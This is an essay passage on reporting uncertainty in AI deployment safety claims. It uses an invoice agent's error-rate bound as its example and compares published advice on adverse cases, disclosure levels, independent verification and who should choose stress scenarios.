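> From January to June 2027, we expect our agent to make fewer than 100 severe errors per million invoices. A severe error is a wrong payment of more than $10,000 or a leak of bank details. The agent made none in 60,000 tests, but half the tests used made-up invoices, and no outsider has checked how closely the tests match real work. If real work is more than twice as risky as the tests, the rate could be above our limit. In the worst case we calculated, it could reach 300 per million, though we do not expect this. One of our four earlier projections was too optimistic. An auditor will check 100,000 real invoices in January, and we will withdraw this claim if the auditor finds five or more severe errors.

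The version for a regulator is denser:

> We claim that version 3 will have fewer than 100 severe failures per million tasks from 1 January to 30 June 2027, with payment limits on and forged invoices included. We saw no failures in 60,000 trials, which gives an upper 95% bound of 50 per million. The bound rises to 100 if we exclude the 30,000 trials with synthetic invoices, and to 300 if the field failure rate is also three times the test rate. The evidence supports the claim only if the field rate is less than n/30,000 times the test rate, where n is the number of trials counted. The auditor verified the graders, which caught all 500 planted errors. No outside party has verified that the trials are independent or that they resemble real use. We will withdraw the claim if there are 5 failures in 100,000 audited tasks. Earlier field rates were 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 2.5 times the bound. The transcripts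 and forged invoices are in a confidential annex, which the auditor has seen.

The public version may leave out the formula, the middle cases and the test of the graders. It should keep the harshest case and the statement that no outsider has checked the main assumption, because either could change a customer's mind. The regulator's version can drop the explanations of terms and put the raw transcripts in an annex, as long as officials can ask for them.

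A short text can convey uncertainty well enough to change decisions. The Institute of Medicine's *Communicating Uncertainty* (2014), the record of a workshop on drugs, describes a randomised trial in which about 3,000 American adults chose between two heartburn drugs, one approved eight years earlier and one new. The drugs had the same benefits and the same known harms. Adding one sentence warning that rare but serious side effects may emerge once more people use a new drug reduced the share choosing it from 66% to 47%. That was probably an improvement, since the new drug had no known advantage to offset the added uncertainty. The researchers also proposed a one-page "Drug Facts Box" that sets out what is known, what researchers are still studying and what is unknown. An AI developer could use the same headings.

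Regulators face a different problem, because a fluent document no longer proves that anyone has understood the system. Barrett and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and the use of AI to write such documents. They propose that decision-makers should show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, an official could work out that if a third of the invoice tests prove unusable, the bound rises to 75 per million and the break-even multiplier falls to 1.33. The researchers devised tests for these abilities but have not tried them on real decision-makers.

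### Where published advice disagrees

Three bodies of advice apply to such a report, each with a different starting point. *Communicating scientific uncertainty* (Fischhoff and Davis, 2014) starts with the reader's decision. A reader may be waiting for a signal to act, choosing among fixed options or trying to create new ones. With the invoice agent, a regulator wants to know when to step in, and a customer wants to know whether the agent makes fewer costly mistakes than a clerk. An engineer deciding whether to add human approval for large payments needs to know what causes the failures. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Science of Science Communication* (2014) lists the steps that Fischhoff and Davis recommend: identify the facts that matter to the decision, describe the uncertainties, estimate their size, draft messages and test whether they work.

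The economist Charles Manski starts with the assumptions behind a projection. The main example in his paper *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) is the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost. In 2010, the office predicted that a major health care reform would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and it gave no range. For the following decade it gave only a broad range, explaining that people's health and doctors' practices were hard to predict, although both could also change within the first ten years. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it is certain about the next six months and vague about everything after that.

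Navaie's code for alignment research begins with the claim and how much harm would follow if it were wrong. For claims used to justify deployment, Navaie asks for independent or adversarial verification and a register of assumptions, known unknowns and ways the system could fail. The developer must also say what the claim does and doesn't imply, when people may rely on it, and what evidence would count against it.

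The three agree that a report needs more than a number, but they would change the invoice report differently. Manski would reverse the order of the cases, since he puts the weakest assumptions first, as in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018). The company would start at 300 per million, then show that the bound falls to 100 if field conditions are no harder than the tests, and to 50 if the AI-written invoices are also realistic. This order suits a regulator, who can stop at the last assumption they believe. It is riskier for the public, who may mistake the first figure for the forecast.

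They also differ on expert judgement. Fischhoff and Davis want scientists to go beyond the statistics and give a range that reflects how well the study was done and how far its results apply to other settings. They cite an experiment in which households cut their electricity use by 2.7% merely because weekly postcards told them they were in a study, an effect as large as those other studies had credited to real energy-saving programmes. An expert who knew this could adjust the range. Manski's law of decreasing credibility is a reason for caution, since such adjustments add assumptions. For the invoice agent, an expert's range would be useful if the expert had a record of good estimates for similar products; otherwise, the table of cases is safer.

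Fischhoff and Davis also disagree with Navaie about how much work a report should require. They want a standard format that scientists can fill in easily, while Navaie accepts a heavy burden when the stakes are high. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations in some substance, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, the result suggests that the "who verified it" column would add more to current practice than another paragraph of caveats. Navaie's code is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that following it leads to fewer wrong claims.

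European food safety officials are more permissive than any of the three. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* allows assessors to conclude simply that something is safe or not safe, if somebody has defined how certain they must be. This could work for AI once regulators agree on such a standard. Until then, each developer would decide for itself how certain to be before calling a system "safe", and readers could not tell from that word what it had decided.

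### Can there be too many cases?

A report can contain so many adverse cases that readers learn nothing from it. If ten assumptions can each hold or fail, there are 1,024 combinations. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* warns that a list of every uncertainty will not necessarily inform policymakers, and advises scientists to select those that matter most to the decision. A long list can also benefit the developer, who can point to an item on it whatever happens. *Fostering trustworthy information* considers it irresponsible to exaggerate uncertainty for strategic reasons or to hide it.

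The break-even point helps decide which cases belong in the summary: those that could plausibly push the result past the limit, alone or together with another. For instance, the auditor's check of the graders doesn't rule out that they miss about 0.6% of failures. This would raise the bound only from 50 to 50.3 per million, so that case can go in an annex. The AI-written invoices use up the whole margin, so that case has to stay in the summary. The summary should also include at least one case in which several assumptions fail together, since a reader can't work out the combined effect from separate results.

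### Does detail help rivals or attackers?

Most of the report's eight parts reveal little that would help a fraudster. The number of tests, the break-even point and the rule for withdrawal are of no use to one, but the forged invoices that came closest to fooling the agent could be. Navaie points out that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial protocols and data on side effects.

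Navaie's code has four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Before a developer can withhold material, a committee that includes a safety reviewer from outside the study must agree. The committee records who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies, and when to review the decision. Its members sign a public log, and anyone can appeal the restriction to a committee with some new members.

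This works less well when the result itself is secret, as with much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its research. If a figure is that sensitive, the developer can show it to a reviewer and publish the conclusion, the reviewer's name and a list of the conclusions that depend on hidden evidence. Readers then have to trust the reviewer. Secrecy also hurts customers. Barrett and colleagues note that companies building products on a frontier model would benefit from its developer's safety case, but developers do not currently make safety cases available to them.

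A developer that adopts such rules may still lose time to competitors that don't. Navaie therefore suggests that regulators, funders and public buyers require them, so that all developers bear the delay.

### Who should choose the adverse cases?

A developer that chooses its own adverse cases can choose mild ones. The invoice company knows that its claim holds as long as field conditions less than double the failure rate. It could publish one adverse case in which they raise the rate by half, report a bound of 75 per million and truthfully announce that the claim had passed a stress test. Publishing the break-even point makes this less misleading, because readers can see how close the limit is. It doesn't help if the company leaves out an assumption, such as the one about AI-written invoices.

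Past errors are a better source of adverse cases than the developer's imagination. The company's record includes a real rate 2.5 times the published bound, so it needs a good reason to use a milder case. Other developers' errors can also be a guide. The worst of OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21, and if the bound were off by that much, the real rate would be 1,050 per million.

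A regulator is the best choice to set a few cases that every developer must calculate, because readers can then compare companies. An outside reviewer who has seen the confidential evidence should add cases specific to the product, and customers could propose others, since they bear the losses. The developer knows its system best, so it should be free to add cases but not remove any. They should all settle the cases before seeing the test results. Developers who know the common cases years ahead may prepare for those and neglect the rest, so the regulator could draw one case at random after the model is finished. Navaie proposes a similar lottery to decide which safety claims get an independent check.

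Officials can also choose a scenario that is too mild, as they did in Europe's 2010 bank stress test. Analysts could correct for this because most banks had published their holdings of government debt. An AI developer's report should let outsiders make similar corrections, so it should state the number of tests of each kind and name who chose each case. It should also list any proposed cases that the developer or regulator rejected, with the reasons.
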